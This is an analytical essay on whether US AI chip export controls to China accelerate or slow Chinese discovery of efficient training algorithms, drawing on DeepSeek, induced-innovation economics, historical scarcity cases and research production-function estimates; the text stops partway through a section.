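# Whether chip export controls speed or slow the discovery of efficient AI algorithms

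## What is being asked and the terms needed to answer it

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. A central aim was to slow Chinese progress in AI. But researchers also keep finding better training methods, which achieve the same result with fewer chips. The effect of the controls therefore depends partly on how they affect the search for such methods, and people who have studied the controls closely disagree even about whether they speed it up or slow it down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions how much progress in algorithms depends on having compute for experiments and whether blocking access to compute increases that progress.

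### The two claims

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software can overcome controls built on hardware thresholds, two months before the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the subject famous. Their main case was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent said it had trained on Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to export legally at the time. Tencent got more from its hardware by using a mixture-of-experts design (which sends each input through a few of many specialised sub-networks), low-precision arithmetic, and software that splits a model across many chips. This is decent evidence that a laboratory can do a lot with restricted hardware, but poor evidence that restriction produces discoveries, since the low-precision number format came from Google and the splitting software from Microsoft, and neither company was short of chips.

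The claim that chip export controls spur the discovery of efficient algorithms dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported a strikingly low training cost for its V3 model. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) says, "Scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that engineers with plenty of computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers focused on training efficiently because they knew they could not build a top model just by buying more computing power. On this view, the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. The commentary also raises a longer-term concern that China will one day make its own leading chips and have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

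A week later, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They grant that scarcity may give an incentive to economise, but argue that "it also constrains experimentation and scaling, limiting the discovery and impact of advances." They compare this to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures and discards most of them before it settles on a formula. A company with more chips can likewise run more experiments.

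Lin and Heim also make three direct replies to the backfire argument. The first is that American companies constantly optimise within fixed budgets too, so efficiency gains need no export control to explain them. That seems right, and it means that only the pressure the controls added counts in favour of the backfire claim. The second is that if less compute really drove better innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. This is less convincing, because leading the field takes an enormous training run, so a startup could discover an excellent method and still not lead. The third is that DeepSeek bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls and trained V3 on chips that the first rules allowed. If so, DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence for either side about what severe scarcity does to research.

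### Compute and the measurement of progress

"Compute" means processing done by AI chips, and people measure it in two ways. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes total operations, measured in FLOP, from hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. Testing a new way of dividing work among chips may require hundreds of them for a short time, which takes a lot of capacity but few total operations. A researcher with only one machine can still perform many operations by running it for a long time. Export controls therefore limit capacity directly but total operations only indirectly, because a laboratory can run the chips it has for longer.

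The dispute depends more on the difference between *training compute*, which goes into the final run that produces a model, and *research compute*, which goes into experiments that look for better methods or check them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest covered scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work, so the search for methods took some unknown part of the remaining 90 percent. The estimate covers only one company in one year, but it shows that the price of a final run can greatly understate what a company spends on developing models. DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576 million for V3 is also the price of a final run and leaves out all earlier experiments. CSIS's *DeepSeek,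 Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* breaks the figure down as 2,788,000 chip-hours at an assumed two dollars each. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which CSIS also cites, put the server spending of DeepSeek and its parent fund at $1.63 billion. That sum buys equipment for many projects, not just V3, but it gives an idea of how much experimenting the smaller figure could leave out.

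*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines the underlying quantity, algorithmic efficiency, by the compute budget needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. The usual estimate, which Barnett adopts, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. RAND's figure of a halving every eight months is nearly the same rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less training compute and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because so few models qualify. Since it is unclear whether the normal pace is threefold or tenfold a year, export controls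 could change it by a fair amount without anyone being able to detect the change in aggregate figures.

Researchers measure the benefit of a single method by its *compute-equivalent gain*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure to compare improvements made to a model after its initial training. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 60 percent on a test, and a new method raises the score to 70 percent with the same number of training operations. Without the method, reaching 70 percent would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The gain is the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller, C′/C, which here is 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test may be worth less overall than five times the compute, because extra training tends to help with everything, while a particular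 method may help only with arithmetic.

The ratio can also depend on how large the model is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f equals 5 when the old method's budget is 5 × 10²⁴. If f is constant, a small laboratory gains the same factor from the method as a large one. If f grows with C, the gain is *scale-dependent*. A laboratory with little compute then gains less from the method and may overlook it, because a small experiment would show hardly any improvement.

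### What the controls have restricted

The rules of October 2022 barred chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. According to CSIS, this shut out Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming H100, but Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which stayed below the interconnect threshold, and sold them legally for about a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the interconnect criterion with performance density, or processing power relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. That ended sales of the A800 and H800 but left the H20 available for sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow conditional sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue, The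 Cipher Brief reports. Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which the 2023 rule did not expressly forbid, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule on remote access has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for covered chips going to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

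"Scarcity" has meant different things at different times. In 2023 a Chinese laboratory could buy chips close to the best in the world, but with slow connections between them. CSIS cites reporting that these chips were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. Later, laboratories lacked processing power itself, though renting it abroad eased the shortage. Sources also disagree about how severe a given restriction is. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, whereas RAND puts its computational performance 6.7 times lower. Tencent's achievement with the H20 is much less impressive if the first figure is used.

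### One policy, two effects

An export control that takes chips away from a laboratory reduces the compute available for its experiments and also puts it under pressure to find more efficient algorithms. A government cannot cause one of these effects without the other, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if it could choose between them.

The *compute effect* is the change in the rate of discovery caused by having less research compute. It is presumably negative or close to zero. The *pressure effect* is the change caused by the incentive scarcity creates, which may raise the rate of discovery or merely alter what researchers look for. Evidence could in principle establish the sign of the sum of the two effects. If the loss of compute alone would halve a laboratory's rate of discovery, scarcity must double the productivity of its research to cancel the loss. This required multiple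 is the *break-even pressure*. A true story about engineers who became ingenious when chips ran short shows that the pressure effect exists, but not that it was large enough to break even.

The discoveries that a chip shortage prompts are easier to see than the ones it prevents. A laboratory that finds a clever way to save compute because it is short of chips publishes a paper, and journalists write about it, but a laboratory that drops an experiment for lack of chips has nothing to publish. Casual observers will therefore tend to favour the backfire claim, whether or not it is true.

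Chinese laboratories would face some pressure to be efficient even without export controls. A Brookings comparison of American and Chinese AI strategies lists the controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and far less access to capital as sources of this pressure.

### Slower, different, or further behind

People who ask whether the controls "work" often run together three questions, and the answers need not agree.

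One reading of the question is whether a constrained laboratory discovers efficient methods more slowly than it would have without the controls. Nobody can observe what the same laboratory would have discovered without them. This is the reading on which the claim that controls speed discovery contradicts the claim that they slow it.

Another question is whether the controls redirect research. The Internet Governance Project, an internet-policy research group, argues that they are turning Chinese AI towards efficiency without slowing it. Its leading example is DeepSeek-OCR, a system that stores a page of text as a compressed image and recovers it with 97 percent accuracy from a tenth as many tokens, the units of data that a model processes. The example fits the claim about direction reasonably well but doesn't support the claim about speed, because a single good result could come from a research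 programme running faster, slower or at its old pace. Barnett also finds redirection plausible. Under tight limits, he argues, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and favour innovations that take less compute to develop. A laboratory that did all of this could still make fewer discoveries in total, even if a larger share of them were about saving compute.

The remaining question is about *capability lag*, the time by which one developer's best model trails the leading one. This depends as much on rivals as on the constrained laboratory. RAND notes that a developer can use an efficiency gain either to recreate an existing capability with less compute or to reach a higher one with the same compute, and that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips can use a published discovery to do the latter. If a rival has ten times the training compute and both sides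 adopt a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, each trains as if it had five times as much compute, and the rival keeps its tenfold advantage. If the gain increases with scale, the rival pulls further ahead. So if methods spread, China's lag could stay the same or grow even if its laboratories discover methods faster. CSIS reports that American companies were soon adapting DeepSeek's techniques. Methods and model outputs also pass from American to Chinese laboratories, so a short lag does not prove that the trailing laboratory is good at discovery.

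Which of these matters depends on the purpose of the controls. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, points out that a government that only wants to stay ahead cares about relative capability, while one that wants to keep a rival from reaching a particular capability cares about the absolute level, so algorithmic progress anywhere weakens its policy. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology-policy organisation, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute are not substitutes at the frontier. His claim is about who leads, and it could be correct even if the controls had made Chinese researchers better at finding efficient methods.

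### Why the compute needs of research matter

The amount of compute needed to find and confirm a better method bears on the dispute more directly than any anecdote about DeepSeek. If that amount is large, the backfire argument is harder to defend. A constrained laboratory could not run some experiments, and ingenuity would have to make up for all the discoveries those experiments would have yielded. Researchers might manage this by finding tests that give the same answer with less compute, but the break-even pressure would be high.

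If the amount is small, the compute effect shrinks towards zero and even a modest pressure effect could outweigh it. The backfire argument is then possible but unproven, because the pressure effect might also be zero, in which case the controls would barely change the rate of discovery. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and concluded that export controls are "unlikely to slow" algorithmic progress in rival states, since the hardware already there is probably sufficient. He did not conclude that the controls speed up progress, and his data could not have shown whether they do, since they come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

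The compute that researchers used also differs from the compute they needed. Barnett counts only the experiments reported in published papers, which leaves out failures, so his totals are too low as a measure of use. He also notes that researchers with less compute could have managed with less, so the same totals may be too high as a measure of need. About half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, but needs are growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will require hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s, which is above the remote-access rule's licensing threshold of about 750.

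## What economics says about scarcity and invention

The claim that chip controls spur invention applies an older idea in economics called *induced innovation*, which holds that when an input becomes scarce, people invent ways to use less of it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) traces the idea to John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices prompts inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive." Thirty years later, H. J. Habakkuk argued that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because workers were scarcer in America, so machines that replaced them were worth more there.

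Acemoglu finds that this reasoning holds less often than one might expect. Scarce labour makes a labour-saving machine more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use any new technology and lowers the profits of the firms that would buy it. In the growth models that economists use most, these two drawbacks outweigh the machine's added appeal, so scarcity slows technology down.

### When scarcity encourages invention

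Suppose output is G(L, Z, θ), where L is the amount of the scarce input, Z stands for all other inputs and θ is the level of technology. Reaching θ costs c(θ). In Acemoglu's main model, one company develops the technology, sells it to everyone else and chooses the θ that maximizes G − c. At that θ, a small further improvement would cost as much as it adds to output, so ∂G/∂θ = c′(θ). If L falls, the company chooses a higher θ only if the loss of L makes the next improvement more valuable.

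The result depends on the sign of ∂²G/∂L∂θ, which measures how better technology changes the *marginal product* of the scarce input, the output that one more unit of it would add. Scarcity encourages technological advance if better technology lowers this marginal product, and discourages advance if better technology raises it. For example, a machine that does a weaver's job lowers what an extra weaver would add, while a faster loom that still needs a weaver may well raise it.

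In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, technology shifts tasks from workers to machines, and a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Employment falls by nearly half, and the level of technology, θ, rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Scarcity encourages technology in this example, but the advance is fairly small compared with the loss of labor.

In earlier work on *directed technical change*, the study of which inputs new technology favours, Acemoglu found that scarcity of an input always biases technology against that input. But he writes that such results "imply almost nothing about the impact of labor scarcity on technological advances." We should therefore expect a laboratory short of chips to turn to methods that rely less on chips, whether or not it discovers more in total.

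The effect of a shortage also depends on who chooses the technology. If competing firms each choose their own methods and choose well, a shortage can change what they do without producing any advance, because it pushes them into methods that were worse when the input was plentiful. American factories, for example, may have adopted machines that would have lowered output in Britain. In Acemoglu's framework, a shortage can produce real advances only if a technology supplier has market power or knowledge spills over from one firm to others. Laboratories that publish their methods create such spillovers, so this requirement weakens the backfire argument less than it would if they kept their methods secret.

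### Do efficient methods save compute?

By Acemoglu's definition, which is stricter than ordinary usage, an efficient training method saves compute only if it makes an additional chip worth less than before. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 makes each chip do the work of five, but an additional chip could then be worth either more or less.

Let L be the number of chips a laboratory has and θ the efficiency of its methods, so that its effective compute is θL. The value of a small improvement in θ is proportional to L times the value of one more unit of effective compute. If the laboratory loses half its chips, the improvement applies to half as many, so finding it becomes more valuable only if the value of one more unit of effective compute more than doubles.

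Scarcity could easily encourage invention in a laboratory with a fixed target, such as matching last year's best American model. Compute is valuable until the laboratory reaches the target and worth little afterwards. A laboratory that wants the best model it can get never reaches such a point, and a better method may make it want more chips. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value, halving the number of chips exactly doubles the value of a unit of compute, and scarcity has no effect on the incentive to invent better methods.

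Acemoglu gives the same condition in terms of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Technology that makes the scarce input more productive can save that input only if σ is below 1, meaning the inputs replace each other poorly. With constant returns to scale, where doubling both inputs doubles output, the ratio of spending on the scarce input to spending on the other must also be below (1 − σ)/σ. At σ = 0.5 this limit is 1, so a laboratory that spent more on compute than on everything else would not meet the condition. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 3. When σ is below 1, scarcity also raises the scarce input's share of total cost, so in this model a mild shortage of compute could encourage efficiency research and a severe one could discourage it.

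This is a problem for the backfire argument, which depends on a low σ for a chip shortage to strengthen the incentive to make chips more productive. If σ is also low in research, where the inputs are experiments and researchers' time, extra staff cannot easily make up for missing experiments. The two values of σ may differ, since one describes making models and the other describes finding methods. Still, anyone who says Chinese engineers can readily replace chips with ingenuity is claiming that σ is high, and a high σ weakens the incentive to make chips more productive.

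Some efficient methods are better candidates for saving compute than others. Acemoglu finds that technology tends to save labour when machines take over workers' tasks. By analogy, a method is a good candidate if it lets people or better data do some of the work chips did. A method whose gain grows with scale is a poor candidate because it is worth most to whoever has the most chips.

### What pressure can change

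The pressure effect has three parts. Scarcity may lead researchers to choose different problems, such as reducing memory use instead of increasing model size. It may make them work harder or select their experiments better, and it may make a laboratory adopt known methods sooner. The first two can produce discoveries, but adopting a known method cannot, even if the resulting model is impressive. Tencent, for example, adopted known methods when it used Google's number format and Microsoft's software on its H20s.

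Economists make a similar distinction. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, separates invention from the development of an idea into a product, and both from diffusion, the spread of that product among users. Incentives affect all three stages, so it is easy to credit a response to scarcity to the wrong one. *Fueling the innovative process*, a paper on oil prices and car patents, gives an example from earlier research on household appliances. Higher energy prices did little to speed up overall technological change, but manufacturers offered more of the efficient models that were already feasible.

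More research effort does not guarantee more discovery either. Popp reports that Jaffe and Palmer compared American industries and found that 10 percent more spending on pollution control went with about 1.5 percent more research and development (R&D) on the subject. They found no evidence that higher spending also went with more patents.

### Cotton during the American Civil War

The best historical test is a cotton shortage that the British textile industry had not planned for. In 1860 Britain got 77 percent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. The Union's blockade of Southern ports then sharply reduced American supplies, and British cotton textile output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which arrived dirty, held its seeds tightly and had short fibres that American saw gins tended to cut.

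Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, compared British patents before, during and after the war in 22 groups of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three groups dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines, which remove dirt. Comparing these with the other 19 groups removes the effect of anything that influenced all these inventors equally.

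Patents in the three groups rose to an estimated 3.1 or 3.5 times the level expected from the other 19, depending on whether the comparison includes the years after the war (the effects are 1.127 and 1.254 in logarithms). Their share of patents in the 22 groups rose from between 4 and 6 percent to over 15 percent, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of picking three groups out of 22, and the real three stood out clearly. Patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a renewal fee after three years also rose, though the strictest statistical test leaves that result uncertain. He roughly estimates that the share of Indian cotton lost as waste fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015), the version published in *Econometrica*, keeps the main conclusion that the shock redirected technology.

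This is strong evidence that scarcity changes which problems inventors work on, but weaker evidence that it makes them invent more. Total patents for preparing and spinning rose, because patents in the other 19 groups did not fall by a matching amount. But patents for weaving and in other industries did not rise, and the data do not show what the inventors would otherwise have worked on.

The response also included adopting existing technology. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, had made no gins before the war and went through four designs in four years. One was the Macarthy gin, which shares its name with a roller gin patented in America in 1840. The firm also took 53 orders to alter a total of at least 1,085 existing carding machines.

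When American cotton became scarce, British inventors mostly learned to use an inferior substitute that had become relatively plentiful. In the theory of directed technical change, a scarce input's high price attracts inventors, but a plentiful input offers a larger market for machines that use it. The second effect is stronger when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, is above 1. Hanlon cites an estimate of 1.96 for σ between Indian and American cotton. The closest equivalent in AI is software that gets an H20 or a Chinese-made chip to do the work of an H100. The cotton case is much less similar to a shortage of all compute, in which there would be no second-rate chips to turn to.

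### Energy prices and patents

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1999) examines American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 technologies, half for supplying energy and half for using less of it. Popp measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by American inventors outside government. He related this share to energy prices in the current and previous year, controlling for government research spending and for how useful earlier patents had been to later inventors, which he estimated from citations.

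A 10 percent rise in energy prices went with about 1.25 percent more patenting, measured as a share, in the same year and 4.6 percent more in the next, so inventors respond quickly. But Popp found that the state of knowledge mattered more. In an average year, changes in the productivity of research moved patenting by 6.8 percent, while changes in prices moved it by 3.4 percent. Even at the height of the energy crisis, prices added only 5.2 percent. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although prices rose until 1981. Popp attributes this partly to diminishing returns, because inventors had used up the better ideas. The published version, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002), also finds strong positive effects of both prices and existing knowledge.

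This result is of limited use to the backfire argument for two reasons. First, Popp's measure is a share, so it shows that inventors moved towards energy, but not that they invented more overall. The same limit applies to an example in Clancy's survey of invention in crises, *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, which reports that the share of American patent applications about remote work jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic. Second, some early energy patents probably contained no new discovery. Patents for supplying energy responded strongly to current prices and negatively to the previous year's, and Popp suggests that inventors had taken some of these ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling.

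### Chinese companies under American restrictions

The most favourable evidence for the backfire argument comes from an earlier American export control on China. In 2007 the United States restricted exports of civilian products with military uses under its "China Military Catch-All Rule". The original list had 77 product categories, but a review by several agencies removed 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that imported the restricted products with firms that imported the removed ones. This is a good design because the removed products had also been candidates for restriction.

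The affected firms sharply reduced their imports of the controlled products. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patents by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Patents in technologies related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 percent. These large effects are evidence against the claim that export controls can only slow a target's research.

The firms did spend more on research, though. Their spending rose by more than their patents, so each patent cost about 5 percent more than before. A firm that loses an imported component can hire engineers to develop a replacement, perhaps one that foreign firms already make. That is valuable to the firm and to China, but it is more like Huawei building its own AI chips than DeepSeek finding a better training method. A copy of a foreign product and a world first would count much the same in patent data if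 both earned a patent.

*The Impact of the Trade War* (2024), however, found no significant effect of American sanctions on Chinese innovation in the years it covered. Some studies of the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies, find that listed Chinese firms filed more patents, while others find that the number and quality of their patents fell. The 2007 episode shows that a positive response is possible, but with results this mixed, it would be a mistake to treat 41 percent as the usual size.

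Tariffs, by contrast, take away customers instead of inputs. *The Impact of the Trade War* attributes a 15.4 percent fall in Chinese R&D spending to the loss of demand from American tariffs. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also finds that firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents. Firms invent when they expect an invention to be profitable, and a smaller market makes that less likely, so hardship alone does not make them inventive.

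### Compute is also an input to research

In the cotton and energy cases, the scarce input was used mainly in production, so inventors could keep working. When mills ran short of American cotton, a machine maker could still test a new gin on a small amount of Indian cotton. An engineer working on industrial waste heat in 1975 did not need much oil. The Chinese firms facing export controls in 2007 could hire more inventors. They may have lost access to some research equipment, which would make their case more like that of chips, but they were able to expand R&D by half, which suggests they could still get most of what they needed for research.

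An AI laboratory that loses chips can run fewer experiments. The cotton and energy studies almost entirely omit this compute effect, because scarcity in those industries took almost nothing away from research. Their estimates are best read as measures of the pressure effect in those industries.

Popp's two price effects add up to an elasticity of 0.587. At that rate, the price of compute would have to more than triple to double the amount of invention, as a break-even pressure of two would require. This is only an illustration, because Popp studied energy rather than compute and measured its share of patents. But it favours the backfire argument, since it treats every patent that moved into energy as an addition to the total.

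The loss of experiments also weakens the incentive to look for efficient methods. Popp notes the economist Hans Binswanger's argument that a firm's response to a more expensive input depends on how productive it expects research to be. If a laboratory can no longer test its ideas properly, research into efficient methods becomes a worse investment just when those methods would be most useful. Managers might reasonably have their engineers adopt methods that others have published instead.

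The analogy is therefore weaker for discoveries that take more compute. A laboratory that can find and check a method on a few chips is in much the same position as the machine maker in Bolton.

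## How far researchers can make up for lost compute

A laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments, but its researchers can recover some of the loss by putting more work into each one. Economists describe this kind of substitution with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Those who have applied it to AI research mostly wanted to know whether AI systems could keep improving AI without new chips. The same formula can be used to calculate the break-even pressure for a given loss of compute.

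### A formula for research

Let A be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, so that A doubles when a given capability takes half as much compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that A improves at this rate:

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into one amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a laboratory that never increases its effort makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

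The pressure effect needs one more number, p, which multiplies research effort:

dA/dt = θA^φ (p·F(K, L))^λ

Without a shortage, p is 1. If scarcity makes researchers choose their experiments so well that each unit of effort yields twice as much, p is 2.

For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard form with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

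The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). As σ approaches 0, effort depends only on whichever input is scarcer, so adding researchers doesn't help without more compute. This σ applies to finding methods and is different from the σ in Acemoglu's condition.

### Break-even pressure

Suppose export controls cut a laboratory's research compute to a third. It discovers methods at θA^φ F(K, L)^λ before the cut and at θA^φ (p·F(K/3, L))^λ afterwards. The two rates are equal when

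p* = F(K, L) / F(K/3, L)

θ, φ and λ all cancel, which is convenient because nobody has measured them well. λ still affects how much a laboratory loses if it falls short. With a break-even pressure of 2.1 and no pressure effect at all, the rate of discovery falls to 48 percent of its old level if λ is 1, but only to 69 percent if λ is 0.5.

For example, suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. At σ = 1, a threefold cut in compute reduces effort to the square root of one third, or 0.58, so p* is 1.7. With σ near 0, effort falls to one third and p* is 3. The table gives other cases, along with the research labour needed to offset the cut if p stayed at 1.

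| σ | Weight on compute | p*, compute cut threefold | p*, compute cut tenfold | Labour needed to offset a threefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 times as much |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3 times as much |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2.0 | 5.5 | no amount is enough |
| near 0 | 1/2 | 3.0 | 10 | no amount is enough |

If compute is cut threefold, changing σ from 2.58 to 1 makes less difference than raising the weight on compute from a half to two thirds. If it is cut tenfold, σ matters far more. We can therefore say something useful about the controls' effect without knowing σ if they have been mild, but not if they become severe.

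A compute shortage could make researchers work longer hours or choose better experiments. Longer hours add only labour, so the laboratory would need the multiples in the last column, which are large or impossible to reach. Choosing better experiments raises the value of the compute as well as the labour, so the smaller multiples under p* apply. The backfire argument is therefore stronger if it relies on researchers choosing better experiments than if it relies on them working longer hours.

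Even the smallest of these multiples would be hard to reach. Patents among Chinese firms rose 41 percent after the 2007 export controls, and a rise of that size would not have offset even a threefold cut in compute at σ = 2.58. However, patents are a crude measure of discovery, and those firms were not AI laboratories.

When σ is near 0, the effect of a cut also depends on whether the laboratory started with more compute than its researchers could use. If it did, the first part of the cut would not slow its research. Setting K and L equal assumes that it had no such surplus, which is reasonable for a company that spends heavily on chips.

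### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The idea is simple. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. If they are poor substitutes, the ratio should have changed little. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula gives

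ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Fitted to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, this gives a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because research on large models may require large experiments. They replaced K with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, those big enough to be informative about the largest models:

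E = xK/T

T is training compute, and x reflects how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

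The two versions give different results because they price the same purchases differently. Over the decade, the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The raw-compute version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so the laboratories were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. In that version, the laboratories spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without it.

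Neither version had a direct measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They admit that this is the coarsest of their variables. It weakens the frontier-experiments version most, because if K is always a third of T, then E is always x/3, and the number of experiments never changes in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. The close fit (an R² of 0.98) is therefore weak evidence for that version, and the estimate of σ reflects how staff numbers moved with prices once training compute is held fixed.

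The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than it looks. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which means compute and labour are complements. An elasticity of 2.58 also implies that, with equal weights on compute and labour, a laboratory with no research compute would keep about a third of its research effort. Researchers can't tell whether a training method works without training something, so the estimate cannot hold that far from the data.

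Both estimates are also hard to apply to export controls, because the method assumes that companies buy as much compute as they want at the going price. A company that faces a legal limit may want much more than it can get, so its purchases are a weaker guide to how useful compute would be to it. DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in the sample, and its data cover only 2023 and 2024.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, fairly calls the findings on substitution inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's study is useful mainly for showing that the answer depends on what kind of experiment research needs, which spending data cannot settle.

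### Smaller models need smaller experiments

In the frontier-experiments version, the number of experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so a laboratory can keep that number constant by shrinking both in the same proportion. This version may therefore be less unfavorable to the backfire argument than its σ suggests, even though that σ is the lowest and so gives the highest break-even pressure.

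Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of compute and puts 1 into its final training run and 9 into research. After a threefold cut it has 3.33 units. If it keeps the same proportions, it trains a model with 0.33 units and has 3 left for research. Each near-frontier experiment now needs a third as much compute as before, because the frontier here is the laboratory's own. The laboratory can therefore run as many of these experiments as it did before the cut, so F does not change and the break-even pressure is 1.

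Now suppose the laboratory still trains a model as large as its rival's. The final run uses 1 unit, which leaves only 2.33 for research. The number of near-frontier experiments falls by a factor of 3.9, and with σ near 0, research effort falls by about as much. This is worse than a threefold cut because the compute needed for the final run does not shrink with the budget. If the rival doubles the size of its model and the laboratory follows, 1.33 units remain for experiments that each need twice as much compute, and the number of experiments falls by a factor of 13.5.

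If this version is right, the effect of export controls on discovery depends on how large a model the constrained laboratory tries to train. A laboratory that is content with smaller models can keep finding better ways to train them as fast as before, although its models will be weaker than they would have been. Its discoveries may also be worth less than they appear, if methods that help small models do little for large ones. A laboratory that tries to match the leaders in scale will quickly have to give up experiments.

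### A one-time cut and slower growth

A cut in compute and a slowdown in its growth have different long-run effects. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a simple model that brings this out. They leave labour out of the research formula altogether:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

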